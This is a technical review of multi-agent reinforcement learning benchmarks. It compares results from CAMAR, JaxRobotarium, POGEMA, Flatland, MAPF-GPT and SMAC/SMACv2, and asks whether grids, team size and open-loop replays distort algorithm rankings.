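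Discrete positions can make a method look more general than it is. When rewards are rare, researchers sometimes give agents a bonus for reaching new states. One such method, NovelD, gives the bonus only the first time a state occurs in an episode, so it has to count visits. Two agents on an 8 by 8 grid can stand in only 64 × 63 = 4,032 arrangements, so repeats are easy to recognise. In continuous space, agents almost never return to exactly the same positions, so nearly every state looks new. Someone who tested NovelD only on grids would have no reason to notice this limitation. *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau et al., 2024) addresses it by replacing the count with a measure of how much a state differs from those earlier in the episode.

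### CAMAR: pathfinding without cells

CAMAR turns multi-agent pathfinding into a continuous problem. Each agent is a disc on a flat surface and has to reach its own goal without hitting obstacles or other agents. At each step it chooses a force, and the simulator updates its velocity v and then its position x:

v ← (1 − d)v + (F + C)Δt/m

x ← x + vΔt

Here F is the force the agent chose, C is the force from any collisions, m is the agent's mass and Δt is the length of the step. The damping d gradually slows the agent down, and the simulator also caps its speed. An agent that stops pushing keeps moving for a while, so to stop quickly it has to push in the opposite direction.

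When two objects overlap, the simulator pushes them apart, with more force the deeper the overlap. Agents in a collision also lose 1 point of reward per step. Agents earn a reward for getting closer to their goals, 0.5 per step at their goals, and another 0.5 when the whole team has arrived. Each agent observes the direction of its goal and the nearest objects within a limited window. Even the walls are made of circles, because a computer can quickly check whether two circles overlap.

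CAMAR also has a second kind of agent, modeled on a two-wheeled robot, that must turn before moving in a new direction. It sets its speed directly, up to a limit, so it can stop from full speed in a single step. In this respect it is no more realistic than an agent on a grid. The main experiments used the force-based agents.

Pshenitsyn and colleagues compared six learning algorithms on two kinds of map, one with randomly scattered obstacles and one with mazes of rooms and corridors. There were 12 maps in all, with 8 or 32 agents. Besides IPPO and MAPPO, they tested two pairs of actor-critic methods. IDDPG and ISAC train each agent on its own information, while MADDPG and MASAC are the versions with centralised critics. (ISAC and MASAC also encourage the policy to stay somewhat random.)

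They also tested RRT*, a planning algorithm that doesn't learn. It grows a tree of possible routes through the free space and gradually finds shorter ones. A simple controller then steers the agent along the chosen route. The table gives the share of agents at their goals at the end of an episode.

| Method | Random maps | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| RRT* planner with controller | 0.68 | 0.69 |
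| IPPO | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| IDDPG | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| MASAC | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| ISAC | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| MADDPG | 0.04 | 0.03 |

One might expect a continuous world to favour the algorithms designed for continuous actions. MADDPG is one of them, and it came last.

The comparison isn't entirely even, though, because the two PPO methods trained for 20 million steps and the other four for 2 million, the same ratio that Papoudakis and colleagues used. The learning curves suggest that the extra training doesn't explain MADDPG's failure, since MAPPO passed 0.60 after about 3 million steps, while MADDPG stayed below 0.15 for its whole run. But it may well explain why IPPO finished ahead of MASAC. IPPO started slowly and kept improving until near the end of training, whereas MASAC learned quickly and then levelled off.

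The way the researchers set up the critics also mattered. MADDPG and MASAC originally used one critic for the whole team. In a separate test on a random map with eight agents, giving each agent its own critic raised MASAC's success rate from 0.26 to 0.44, though MADDPG stayed at 0. (Pshenitsyn and colleagues write that MASAC did worse than ISAC, but its success rate is higher in all of their results.)

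The planner had a different advantage, because it knew the whole map and the learning agents saw only their surroundings. This probably matters most in mazes, where a wrong turn can lead a long way from the goal. When Pshenitsyn and colleagues added sample routes from RRT* to the agents' observations, IPPO's success rate in mazes rose from 0.21 to 0.51, while MAPPO's hardly changed. Much of IPPO's difficulty therefore seems to have been finding the way. The planner was worse at avoiding other agents, because it planned each route as if the others weren't there. In mazes, its agents had about three collisions for every 100 steps an agent took, and MAPPO's had almost none.

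### Would the algorithms rank differently on a grid?

These results show which methods do well in CAMAR, but not whether a grid would have ranked them differently. Testing that would require running the same algorithms on grid and continuous versions of the same task, with maps, rewards and training kept as similar as possible.

The closest study is probably *JaxRobotarium* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which rebuilt Level-Based Foraging and RWARE for small wheeled robots. The robots are real and belong to the Robotarium, a laboratory where researchers can run experiments remotely. The simulator models how these robots move, and a safety program changes any command that would make them collide. Jain and colleagues trained QMIX, MAPPO, IPPO and a newer method called PQN on eight tasks, with five runs each. PQN learns action values as QMIX does, but without storing old episodes.

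No algorithm was best at every task. In the continuous warehouse, PQN's robots delivered 5.9 shelves per episode, QMIX's 3.6, IPPO's 1.1 and MAPPO's none. In foraging, IPPO came first with 1.3 items, while PQN's robots collected 0.3. The comparison covers only the robot versions, so it doesn't show whether the algorithms would rank differently on the grids.

Continuous motion alone doesn't determine which algorithm performs better. In CAMAR, MAPPO's success rate was at least twice IPPO's on both kinds of map. In JaxRobotarium, IPPO's average reward matched or exceeded MAPPO's on all eight tasks. Jain and colleagues think this is because their robots can usually see their neighbours, so MAPPO's extra information adds little.

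They also found that rankings could change between the simulator and the real robots. They tested each algorithm's best policy five times in both settings. In the simulated warehouse, PQN delivered 1.0 shelf per episode and QMIX 0.8. On the real robots, PQN delivered 0.8 and QMIX 6.2. In Predator-Prey, where the robots try to tag a more agile prey, PQN led by 4.4 tags to 0.4 in simulation, but QMIX again led on the real robots, by 3.6 to 1.4.

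Jain and colleagues suggest that small differences in the robots' positions changed how the prey reacted, and that these effects built up. When they trained the robots with random noise in their actions, PQN led in both settings, with 6.7 tags to 1.7 in simulation and 4.7 to 1.8 on the real robots. With only five tests per policy, some of the original reversal could be luck. QMIX's score of 6.2 shelves, for example, has a standard error of 2.7. Still, a grid differs from real robots far more than this simulator does, so rankings on grids are probably not always reliable, though no one has yet run the experiment to test this.

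### Grid plans on realistic robots

Pathfinding researchers have tested the effects of a grid more directly. They have a program plan paths under simplified assumptions, then have realistic simulated robots carry out the plan. These planning programs don't learn, so the experiments are evidence about the simplified model, not about how learning algorithms rank.

In *Multi-Agent Path Finding with Real Robot Dynamics and Interdependent Tasks* (2024), Lehoux-Lebacque, Silander and colleagues studied a warehouse with large robots that carry heavy objects. A robot may take up several places on the planner's map at once, and often can't turn around in an aisle. In one experiment, they planned paths as if robots could stop and reach full speed instantly. They simulated 100 scenarios with four robots, and every one ended in a collision within five minutes, half of them within the first minute. When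 they made the even simpler assumption that every move between neighbouring places takes the same time, the robots collided after two moves.

Timing errors probably caused these crashes. Each time a loaded robot stops and starts again, it falls 0.8 seconds behind a plan that ignores acceleration. These delays add up until two robots that the plan had kept apart reach the same place at the same time. Long braking distances can't explain the crashes. The simulated robots had a top speed of 0.2 m/s and braked at 0.25 m/s² when loaded, so they could stop within 8 centimetres.

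One way to prevent such collisions is to make every robot wait until all have finished the current move. But then, as *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution* points out, the whole fleet moves at the pace of its slowest robot. A more flexible method, the Action Dependency Graph, keeps the order of the plan's moves but drops their timing. If the plan sends robot A through a cell before robot B, B has to wait until A reports that it has left. This makes a grid plan safe to carry out, but a delay to one robot can spread to many others.

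*Analyzing Planner Design Trade-offs for MAPF under ADG-based Realistic Execution* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much time robots lose when they follow grid plans in this way. The simulated robots moved at up to 0.5 m/s and turned at up to 30 degrees per second, on cells one metre wide, so a robot needed at least 2 seconds to cross a cell and 3 seconds to make a quarter-turn. A standard grid plan counts crossing a cell as one step but allows no time for turning.

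When the planner accounted for turns, the average time robots needed to reach their goals fell by 27–33%. Including speed and acceleration cut it by a further 17–20%. These more realistic plans were faster than even the best possible plans on the standard grid, so robots following a perfect solution to the grid problem can still take longer to reach their goals than robots following an imperfect solution to a more realistic problem. However, accounting for turns reduced the number of robots the planner could handle by up to 40%.

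Yan, Li and colleagues found that the number of steps in a grid plan still correlated strongly with the real execution time on every map. Predictions based on steps alone had an average error of about 18%, and adding the number of turns reduced it to 7%. A planner that needs half as many steps as another is therefore almost certainly better in practice, but with a saving of only 1 or 2%, the robots may not finish any sooner.

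A grid can also hide progress. *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution* describes a neural network that predicts how long real robots would take to carry out a plan, which a planner can use to choose between plans. In simulation, this removed up to 21% of the delay left by an ordinary planner, where delay is the extra time taken compared with robots that never have to wait or slow down. A complete system, which also improved the order in which robots passed through shared places, cut total execution time on real robots by up to 15.3%. A benchmark that counts only grid steps would miss most of this improvement, because two plans with the same number of steps can take very different amounts of time.

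### The case for grids

Skrynnik and colleagues defend the use of grids in POGEMA. Their main example is automated warehouses, where they say robots actually move synchronously, one standard move at a time. They also cite several studies on transferring grid plans to robots that accelerate slowly or follow instructions imprecisely. In their view, pathfinding on a grid captures the central difficulty of all multi-agent navigation, which is coordinating agents so that they reach their goals quickly without colliding.

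Some of the evidence supports them. On the warehouse map that Yan, Li and colleagues tested, planning for acceleration helped little once the planner accounted for turns. They suspect this is because the robots' paths overlapped less than on other maps. POGEMA's collision rule is also less artificial than it seems, because the safety program in JaxRobotarium does a similar job by changing dangerous commands before the robots carry them out. Jain and colleagues recorded no collisions in any of their main experiments.

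But the warehouse that Lehoux-Lebacque and colleagues studied had narrow aisles and heavy robots, and plans that ignored acceleration failed there every time. They point out that an earlier transfer to real robots succeeded because those robots moved much as the simple model assumed. The defence is therefore reasonable for some robots and buildings, and anyone who relies on it should check whether it applies to theirs.

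The defence is also stronger for planners than for learned policies. A planner decides in advance who goes first at each crossing, and a system like the Action Dependency Graph can enforce that order even if some robots are late. A learned policy chooses each move based on what the agent currently observes, so if one robot is late, its neighbours see something different from what they would have on the grid and may choose different moves. The studies of grid plans don't test how well learned policies cope with this.

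Some of the missing realism would be easy to add. Yan, Li and colleagues found that accounting for turns brought the largest improvement, and a grid world can do that by giving each agent a direction to face, as RWARE already does. POGEMA's agents can move in any of the four directions without turning. If turning took them a time step, positions, actions and time would still be discrete, and researchers could keep using QMIX and grid-based planners.

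## What happens as the number of agents grows

Pshenitsyn and colleagues' second criticism is that some realistic environments scale poorly to many agents. Adding agents slows the simulator, which has to move each of them at every step. It also gives the learning algorithm more behaviour to coordinate, so the algorithm may need more training or fail altogether. A faster chip helps with the slowdown but may do little about the coordination problem.

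### Counting joint actions

On the SMAC map 27m_vs_30m, each of the 27 Marines has 36 actions, 30 of which are attacks on particular enemies. The team therefore has 36²⁷ joint actions, or about 10⁴².

This number overstates the difficulty, because the team doesn't have to learn about every combination separately. If each Marine's best action didn't depend on what the others did, the team could find its best joint action with 27 × 36 = 972 comparisons. QMIX needs only 972 comparisons because it scores each agent's actions separately. In the game, the Marines' best actions do depend on each other, since they should concentrate their fire without wasting shots on an enemy that is about to die. But a Marine rarely needs to know exactly what all 26 others are doing.

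In pathfinding, this dependence is easier to measure. Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* that an agent's next move can only cause a collision with agents in the 12 nearest cells. A team of 256 agents with five actions each has about 10¹⁷⁹ joint actions, but each agent still only needs to avoid collisions with agents in those 12 cells. How crowded the cells are is therefore what matters. If agents are spread evenly over a 19 by 19 map, each has on average about 0.2 others in its 12 cells when there are 8 agents, and about 2 when there are 64.

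An experiment in the same paper fits this picture. The paper's policy, LC-MAPF, lets neighbouring agents exchange messages before each move. When Vyaltsev and colleagues blocked all messages from other agents in mazes of about this size, teams of 8 still solved 96% of them, but the success rate of teams of 64 fell from 87% to 6%. The policy had always trained with messages, which probably exaggerates the drop. Crowding also connects agents that are far apart, because a blocked agent in a corridor blocks the one behind it.

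### Training a large team

Researchers usually train one network and give every agent a copy. The number of weights to learn then doesn't grow with the team, and each step provides one observation per agent to learn from. The copies can still act differently because they observe different things. In an extreme example, *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) trains one policy for each of two types of building, in 27 minutes total, and uses both in systems of 7 to 1,000 agents. The problem suits this method unusually well because each agent's state changes independently of the others'.

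A value function that uses the whole team's information is harder to scale. In the simplest design, its input is all the agents' observations joined end to end. POGEMA gives each agent 363 numbers, so the input has 2,904 numbers for 8 agents and 92,928 for 256. With this design, a network built for one team size also has to be retrained for another. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* puts the usual limit for centralised training at a few dozen agents.

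CAMAR's results hint that long inputs hurt performance. Adding the sample routes that helped IPPO in mazes cut MASAC's success rate on random maps from 0.28 to 0.05, while ISAC, its independent counterpart, improved slightly. But the routes did little harm to MAPPO, which also has a centralised value function. Pshenitsyn and colleagues averaged their main results over maps with 8 and 32 agents, so those results don't show how success changed with team size.

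A shared reward also becomes less informative. If the team receives the average of its members' rewards, as in one version of POGEMA, an agent that reaches its goal adds 0.125 to the reward in a team of 8 and 0.004 in a team of 256. Credit assignment, or working out whether an agent's own move helped, also gets harder because more teammates affect the same reward.

An experiment on team size has to hold other things constant. *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a careful design for teams of 2 to 128 agents. The grid grows with the team to keep about 50 cells per agent, so larger teams aren't more crowded. Each team trains on about 2 billion observations, summed over its agents, so 4 agents can train on up to 279,018 batches of episodes, but 128 agents on only 1,526. Giving both teams the same number of batches would instead give the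 larger team 183 times as many observations as the smaller one. Neither rule is obviously fairer, so a claim that an algorithm learns equally fast in large teams depends on whether training is measured in observations or batches.

### Steps and observations

The same ambiguity affects simulation speed. Pshenitsyn and colleagues ran 2,000 copies of CAMAR at once on one GPU and measured over 100,000 steps per second with fewer than 16 agents and over 10,000 with 128. In a separate test with more obstacles, CAMAR ran at about 1,400 steps per second with 800 agents. VMAS, an earlier simulator for robot teams in continuous space, fell from about 20,000 steps per second with 4 agents to 500 with 128, though the paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for VMAS.

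| Agents | CAMAR | VMAS | MPE, 2 obstacles | MPE, 1,120 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 338,000 | 16,000 | 600,000 | 11,800 |
| 16 | 99,000 | 5,500 | 1.2 million | 11,900 |
| 32 | 50,000 | 2,700 | 700,000 | 11,100 |
| 128 | 13,000 | 447 | 200,000 | 7,700 |

These are steps per second for the whole team, and a step with 128 agents yields 128 observations. CAMAR produced about 1.4 million observations per second with 4 agents and 1.7 million with 128, while VMAS fell only from 64,000 to 57,000. If the agents share a network, each observation is a training example, so a larger team doesn't reduce the supply of training data. But observations from the same step describe the same moment, so they are probably less useful than an equal number from separate episodes.

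The table also contradicts the paper's statement that MPE cannot scale efficiently to hundreds of agents. With 128 agents and two obstacles, MPE ran 15 times as fast as CAMAR. With 1,120 obstacles, the same number as in CAMAR, MPE was slower than CAMAR, but it was already slow with four agents, so the obstacles caused most of the slowdown. The statement may still be true of the original MPE, which doesn't run on a GPU and isn't in the speed comparison.

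POGEMA can hold a million agents on one map. At that size, Skrynnik and colleagues measured about 69,000 observations per second on an ordinary processor, or about one step every 15 seconds. A 256-step episode would take about an hour, which is fast enough to test a finished policy but not to train one that needs millions of steps.

### Twelve methods on the same grids

Skrynnik and colleagues also tested how well 12 algorithms can steer large teams on six sets of maps. Random maps and mazes about 20 cells wide held 8 to 64 agents, a warehouse held up to 192, and pieces of city maps held up to 256. The fifth set had puzzles on 5 by 5 grids, where two to four agents have to make way for each other, and the sixth had whole city maps with a single agent.

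Two of the methods, LaCAM for the one-shot version and RHCR for the lifelong one, are central planners, which see the whole map and choose every agent's moves. Five are specialised pathfinding methods that combine learning with aids such as route search or communication. The remaining five are general learning algorithms. Four of these are related: QMIX; VDN, which adds up the agents' scores; QPLEX, which can represent more kinds of dependence between agents; and IQL, which trains each agent independently. The fifth, MAMBA, learns a model of the world and lets agents communicate.

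The benchmark has six metrics. Performance, out-of-distribution and cooperation share a formula but use different maps: random maps and mazes for the first, city pieces for the second, and puzzles for the third. In the one-shot version, the formula is

score = (lowest sum of costs achieved by any method) / (this method's sum of costs),

where the sum of costs is the total number of steps all agents take to reach their goals. A team that doesn't get every agent to its goal scores 0. The lifelong version uses throughput, the number of goals reached per step, divided by the best method's throughput. Coordination is 1 minus the number of collisions per agent per step. Pathfinding compares a lone agent's route with the shortest one. Scalability compares the growth in computing time with the growth in team size, and equals 1 when both double together.

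LaCAM was clearly the best one-shot method, followed by the specialised methods SCRIMP and DCC. The general learners were far behind, and on the city pieces they solved no problems, even with 64 agents, the smallest team tested there.

Part of this failure comes from the strict definition of success, which requires every agent to reach its goal. If each agent had an independent 99% chance of doing so, a team of 64 would succeed 53% of the time and a team of 256 only 8% of the time. A team's success rate can therefore fall sharply as agents are added, even if each agent is as good as before.

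Team size alone does not seem to explain the rest of the poor results, because the same algorithms also did badly with two to four agents, and even with one.

| Method | Type | Puzzles solved | Sum of costs on puzzles | Steps for one agent to cross a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaCAM | Planner | 100% | 21 | 180 |
| SCRIMP | Specialised | 85% | 78 | 756 |
| DCC | Specialised | 74% | 94 | 190 |
| QPLEX | General | 51% | 235 | 795 |
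| IQL | General | 47% | 250 | 1,097 |
| VDN | General | 45% | 242 | 1,114 |
| MAMBA | General | 40% | 174 | 416 |
| QMIX | General | 35% | 253 | 1,056 |

(Skrynnik and colleagues write that QMIX cooperated best among the general learners, but it solved the fewest puzzles.)

Training also differed between the groups. The specialised methods used networks already trained by their developers, while Skrynnik and colleagues trained the general learners themselves. They used only 8 agents in small mazes, after larger teams gave very poor results. Most of the algorithms stopped improving within a million steps, whereas CAMAR's PPO methods trained for 20 million. The comparison also left out MAPPO, the best learner in CAMAR. The results therefore show that these versions of QMIX and its relatives were bad at pathfinding, but they don't rule out training better ones.

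In the lifelong version, the general learners did much better. On the city pieces, QPLEX reached 94% of RHCR's throughput with 64 agents and 82% with 256, while QMIX reached 87% and 79%. Both beat ASwitcher, a specialised method. One reason is probably that throughput counts each goal separately, so a few stuck agents lower it only slightly. Another is that the general learners received observations designed for Follower, one of the specialised lifelong methods. On the puzzles, QPLEX reached only 40% of RHCR's throughput. The cells and moves are the same in both versions, so a researcher could make QPLEX look hopeless or competitive just by choosing when an agent gets a new goal.

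### What a planner reveals

Results from the planner LaCAM show that every puzzle has a solution and that SCRIMP's agents took nearly four times as many steps as necessary. Without this comparison, the puzzle results would suggest that SCRIMP was close to solving the task. Comparing learning algorithms with each other only ranks them. Including a planner also shows how much they could improve, which is unknown for most StarCraft maps.

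Some planners are slow with large teams, and researchers such as Pshenitsyn and colleagues sometimes cite this to justify learning, but other planners are fast. The planner RHCR needed 17 hours of computing for all the lifelong warehouse tests, while the learned method Follower needed 0.7. In the one-shot warehouse tests, the planner LaCAM needed 0.24 hours, compared with 16.5 for SCRIMP and 0.14 for QMIX, which are both learned. In *Local Guidance for Configuration-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2025), planners based on LaCAM solved all 644 test problems with 200 to 1,000 agents within the 30-second limit for each.

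LaCAM also avoids examining every joint action. It searches through arrangements of the whole team and uses a fast rule called PIBT to propose the next one. PIBT gives some agents priority and lets them push others out of the way.

The comparison is arguably unfair, because a central planner such as LaCAM knows where every agent is and controls them all, while a decentralised agent sees only its surroundings. Even the best possible decentralised policy might perform worse than LaCAM, so the gap between LaCAM and learned policies reflects both missing information and poor learning. Two other projects help separate these causes.

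### Trains with nothing hidden

In 2020, the Swiss, German and French railways sponsored Flatland, a competition in which trains run on tracks laid over a grid. A train can choose a direction only at a switch and can never reverse, so two trains that meet head-on are stuck for the rest of the episode. Trains also break down at random for 20 to 50 steps. *Flatland Competition 2020* (Laurent, Watson and colleagues, 2021) describes the results. Each environment's score was 1 minus the average share of the time limit that the trains used. A team's total was the sum of its scores on all the environments it got through in 8 hours.

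| Entry | Total score | Trains that arrived | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner (winner) | 297.5 | 98.6% | 363 |
| Best learner | 214.2 | 78.5% | 336 |
| Second learner | 181.5 | 88.1% | 229 |
| Fourth learner | 127.9 | 66.4% | 230 |

The winning planner sorts the trains by priority and finds each one the fastest path that avoids the trains already planned. It then repeatedly replans small groups of trains to save time. A basic version without this second stage scored 282.6, far ahead of the best learner.

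The objection about hidden information is weaker here, because every team could read the simulator's full state. The learners' agents still observed only part of it, since their designers had to choose features that the network could learn from and the computer could calculate quickly. The best learner, which used PPO with communication, looked at most three branches ahead along the track and had trained only in fairly small environments. All the learners needed hand-written rules to limit traffic. The best one, for example, let a train depart only if a separate network predicted that it would probably arrive.

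Scores began to fall at about the point where each new test added eight trains instead of one. Laurent and colleagues attribute the planner's advantage to its centralised search for coordinated manoeuvres, and note that one deadlock can cause many others.

### Teaching a local policy to imitate a planner

Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues (2024) tested the role of information more directly in *MAPF-GPT*. They gave LaCAM 3.75 million pathfinding problems with 16, 24 or 32 agents. From its solutions, they extracted a billion examples, each pairing what an agent would have seen locally with what it did next. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network used in chatbots, to imitate LaCAM by predicting its action from the local observation, without any trial and error.

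The resulting policy came much closer to LaCAM than earlier learned methods had. The largest version solved 99% of the puzzles with four agents, compared with 76% for SCRIMP and 54% for DCC. Its sum of costs was 11.4 with two agents and 66 with four, compared with 10.4 and 33 for LaCAM. Much of the earlier gap was therefore avoidable, even for agents that see only other agents nearby. The rest could come from missing information or from imperfect imitation.

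MAPF-GPT also did better than SCRIMP and DCC on random maps and mazes, with up to twice as many agents as in training. But it only matched SCRIMP on the city pieces, and lost to it in the warehouse with more than 128 agents. (Skrynnik and colleagues and Andreychuk and colleagues both had to correct SCRIMP's scores in later versions of their papers, because of a technical error in how they had run it.)

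The policy sees only part of the map, but for every cell in sight it receives the distance to the agent's goal, calculated by an ordinary search of the whole map. The network had learned to avoid other agents but relied on this search to find its way. When Andreychuk and colleagues removed the distances from a smaller version, its success rate fell from 98% to 26% on random maps and from 94% to 12% in the warehouse.

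A planner's score isn't always the best possible one. In *MAPF-GPT*'s lifelong tests in the warehouse, Follower reached 2.73 goals per step and the planner RHCR reached 2.35. Skrynnik and colleagues concluded that RHCR led on everything except scalability, but they used the warehouse only to measure computing time, so their conclusion doesn't reflect this result. A planner's score is a true upper limit only if its solutions are proven optimal, and optimal planners can't handle teams of this size.

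### Thousands of agents

By 2026, learned policies could steer thousands of agents on a grid. Vyaltsev and colleagues ran LC-MAPF, which also learns by imitating a planner, with up to 5,000 agents on maps of 256 by 256 cells, where it took 0.65 seconds per step. On POGEMA, it had the highest or joint highest success rate among the learned methods they compared, but on mazes its sum of costs was still about 1.4 times that of LaCAM*, a version of LaCAM that keeps improving its solution.

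These large teams had more room, with one agent for every 13 cells, compared with about one for every 6 when 64 agents share a small maze. Narrow passages were evidently a bigger problem than team size. With obstacles on 20% of the cells, 5,000 agents reached their goals in 559 steps. With obstacles on 30%, teams of 2,000 or more failed to finish within 2,048 steps, though 1,000 agents needed only 532.

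Vyaltsev and colleagues also warn against letting a central program make the final decision on agents' moves. A common technique uses PIBT to replace moves that would collide, so the resulting score partly measures PIBT. When they added PIBT to five learned methods, their ranking changed. On random maps, MAPF-GPT now solved the most problems, while HMAGAT solved the fewest but had the best typical solution quality.

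Running a policy with thousands of agents is much easier than training it with them. MAPF-GPT was never trained with more than 32 agents. *SCoUT* (2026) trains directly on large teams, in grid-world battles of up to 100 agents against 100, and notes that earlier work on structured communication usually stopped at 64 against 64. Teams of 100 are several times the size of SMAC's largest team, but far smaller than the simulators can hold.

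Planners have meanwhile moved further ahead. *Scaling Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding to More Realistic Settings* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the planner that won the overall track of a 2023 competition sponsored by Amazon Robotics. It steered up to 10,000 robots, which had to turn before moving in a new direction, with one second of planning per step. The planner starts from PIBT's moves and uses the remaining time to improve them on several processor cores.

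Its weakest result came on a small map where 800 robots shared 819 free cells. There it used PIBT alone and reached 81% of the best throughput among all entries, compared with at least 97% on every other map. Crowding is still a research problem for planners. *Goal-Branching LaCAM* (2026) introduces a way to clear jams that require several agents to move away from their goals at once.

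## StarCraft battles that agents can win without observing them

Pshenitsyn and colleagues directed their third complaint, that tasks are too simple, at worlds like MPE. A StarCraft battle looks far more complex, as it can involve 27 agents, several kinds of unit, difficult terrain and enemies that return fire. By 2022, the best algorithms were winning nearly every battle on most SMAC maps. Ellis and colleagues investigated how much of this success depended on agents reacting to what they saw, and found that on several maps, agents that saw almost nothing won just as often.

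### Why a replay can be optimal

A closed-loop policy reacts to what the agent observes, while an open-loop policy receives only the time step and the agent's identity, so it replays a learned sequence of actions. If every episode starts in the same state and the same actions always have the same effects, at least one optimal team policy is open-loop.

The proof is short. Let α be a sequence of joint actions for a whole episode. Because the start and the dynamics are deterministic, α always leads through the same states and earns the same discounted reward, G(α). A policy π that uses observations may produce different sequences in different episodes, for example because its observations are noisy. If it produces α with probability P(α), its expected reward is

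J(π) = Σ P(α) G(α) ≤ max G(α).

A policy's expected return is an average over the action sequences it might produce, so the best single sequence earns at least as much as any policy. Each agent can memorise its own part of that sequence and play it back. If the optimal policy is deterministic, that sequence can be recorded from one of its episodes.

Suppose two foragers, A and B, stand in the same row with one empty column between them. A heavy food item lies in that column, one row up. If both agents move up, they will be on either side of the item and can lift it together on the second step. If every episode starts this way, the sequence "up, lift" always collects the item, so the agents don't need to observe anything.

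If a coin toss decides whether the item lies one row up or one row down, agents that can see it still collect it every time. A fixed sequence of actions can be right for only one of the two positions, so it succeeds in at most half of the episodes. Random dynamics can have the same effect, for instance if moves sometimes fail and the agents have time to correct them. But randomness defeats a fixed sequence only if different situations require different actions.

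A SMAC map is much closer to the first version of this example than to the second. Samvelyan and colleagues gave each map its own armies and starting positions, and a script makes the enemy attack at the start of every battle. The battles aren't perfectly deterministic, so it takes an experiment, not just the proof, to settle whether a replay is good enough.

### Agents that know only the time step

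Ellis and colleagues trained two versions of MAPPO for 10 million steps with three seeds. The closed-loop version received the usual observations. The open-loop version received only the time step and the agent's identity, although its value function could use the full state during training. They also tried an open-loop version of QMIX on the maps that open-loop MAPPO couldn't completely solve.

Open-loop MAPPO performed as well as the normal version on 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane. The bane_vs_bane result is weak evidence, because both versions were already winning about 80% of their battles early in training. Open-loop QMIX also did well on MMM2, one of the maps SMAC labels super-hard.

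Observations helped a great deal on other maps. On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m, open-loop agents won a substantial share of their battles, but normal agents won many more. On corridor and 2c_vs_64zg, open-loop MAPPO learned nothing useful, while normal MAPPO learned to win. Open-loop QMIX succeeded on 2c_vs_64zg, so MAPPO had failed to find a good action sequence that existed there. The open-loop approach failed altogether only on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m.

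Given these results, a higher win rate may not mean that agents have become better at reacting to what they observe. QSIM nearly doubled QMIX's win rate on MMM2, but it could have done so by finding a better sequence of actions. Finding such a sequence can still be difficult, and Ellis and colleagues give the example of focused fire, in which the agents attack the same enemy together until it dies. MAGIC's gains are harder to explain this way, because three of its five SMAC maps are among the four on which open-loop agents failed.

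The open-loop agents still received some information about the battle. At every step, SMAC lists the actions available to each agent, and Michalski notes that the program stops with an error if an agent chooses anything else. An agent can attack an enemy only when that enemy is within range, so the list shows which enemies are close. Ellis and colleagues gave this list to both versions.

Even a policy that ignores observations can benefit from this list. Suppose every agent learns to prefer attacking enemy 1, then enemy 2 and so on, and to move east if it can't attack anyone. The agents will walk towards the enemy, open fire when someone comes within range, and often concentrate on the same target. The list can even reveal more than the observations. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when experimenters reduce agents' sight to a radius of 5, the list may still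 show that they can attack an enemy outside that radius. Strictly speaking, Ellis and colleagues therefore showed that agents can win some battles with very little information rather than none.

### Predicting values from the time step

In a second test, Ellis and colleagues measured how much QMIX's value estimates depend on observations. They trained QMIX normally, three times on each of nine maps, and recorded about 12,000 battles by each trained team. They then trained a new network to predict the values QMIX assigned during those battles. In the extreme case, they replaced all information about the agents and their enemies with zeros, so the network had little information except how many steps had passed.

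The table gives the typical prediction error as a percentage of the average value. It includes eight of the nine maps and three from SMACv2, the replacement benchmark that Ellis and colleagues designed.

| Map | Could an open-loop policy learn to win? | Error, nothing hidden | Error, everything hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27m_vs_30m | Yes | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| 8m_vs_9m | Yes | 3.6% | 6.1% |
| 2c_vs_64zg | Yes | 1.8% | 7.2% |
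| MMM2 | Yes | 3.8% | 8% |
| corridor | No | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | No | 4.1% | 8.7% |
| 6h_vs_8z | No | 5.2% | 12% |
| 5m_vs_6m | No | 14% | 21% |
| SMACv2, Protoss, 5 against 5 | No | 6.0% | 18% |
| SMACv2, Terran, 5 against 5 | No | 9.5% | 24% |
| SMACv2, Zerg, 5 against 5 | No | 16% | 33% |

With everything hidden, the error was below 10% on seven of the nine SMAC maps. Ellis and colleagues' conclusion that the observations "do not really inform" the values is too strong for some maps. On 2c_vs_64zg, hiding everything quadrupled the error. The values on corridor were almost as predictable as those on MMM2, but no open-loop policy learned to win on corridor.

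A value can be easy to predict simply because a trained team's battles all unfold similarly, with less reward left to collect as time passes. Choosing the better of two actions may still depend on a difference in value smaller than the prediction error. The open-loop experiment measures win rates directly, so it is better evidence about what agents need to observe.

### Random teams and starting positions

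SMACv2 changes three things to make replays fail. First, it draws each team at random. Ellis and colleagues divided the maps between the game's three races, because StarCraft doesn't allow mixed teams. Each race has two ordinary unit types, each with a 45% chance of appearing, and a special type with a 10% chance. When the sides are equal in size, they get the same units. The special types are rare because they can distort a battle. For example, Banelings roll into their enemies and explode, and when there are many of them, agents learn to hide in the corners and wait for the enemy's Banelings to blow themselves up.

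Second, SMACv2 varies where units start. In some battles, the agents start at random positions on one side of the map, and the enemies at the mirror-image positions on the other. In others, the agents start in the centre, with enemies along the four diagonals. Third, sight and attack ranges depend on the type of unit, whereas SMAC gave every unit the same ranges.

An agent therefore doesn't know its unit type or starting position before a battle. There are 3⁵ = 243 ways to assign three types to five agents, even before counting positions, and no single sequence of actions is likely to suit them all. Open-loop MAPPO failed to learn a good policy on any of the 15 maps, including some where normal MAPPO and QMIX won often. This also partly answers the concern about the list of available actions, because open-loop agents should have done better on SMACv2 too if the list were enough to win battles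 by itself.

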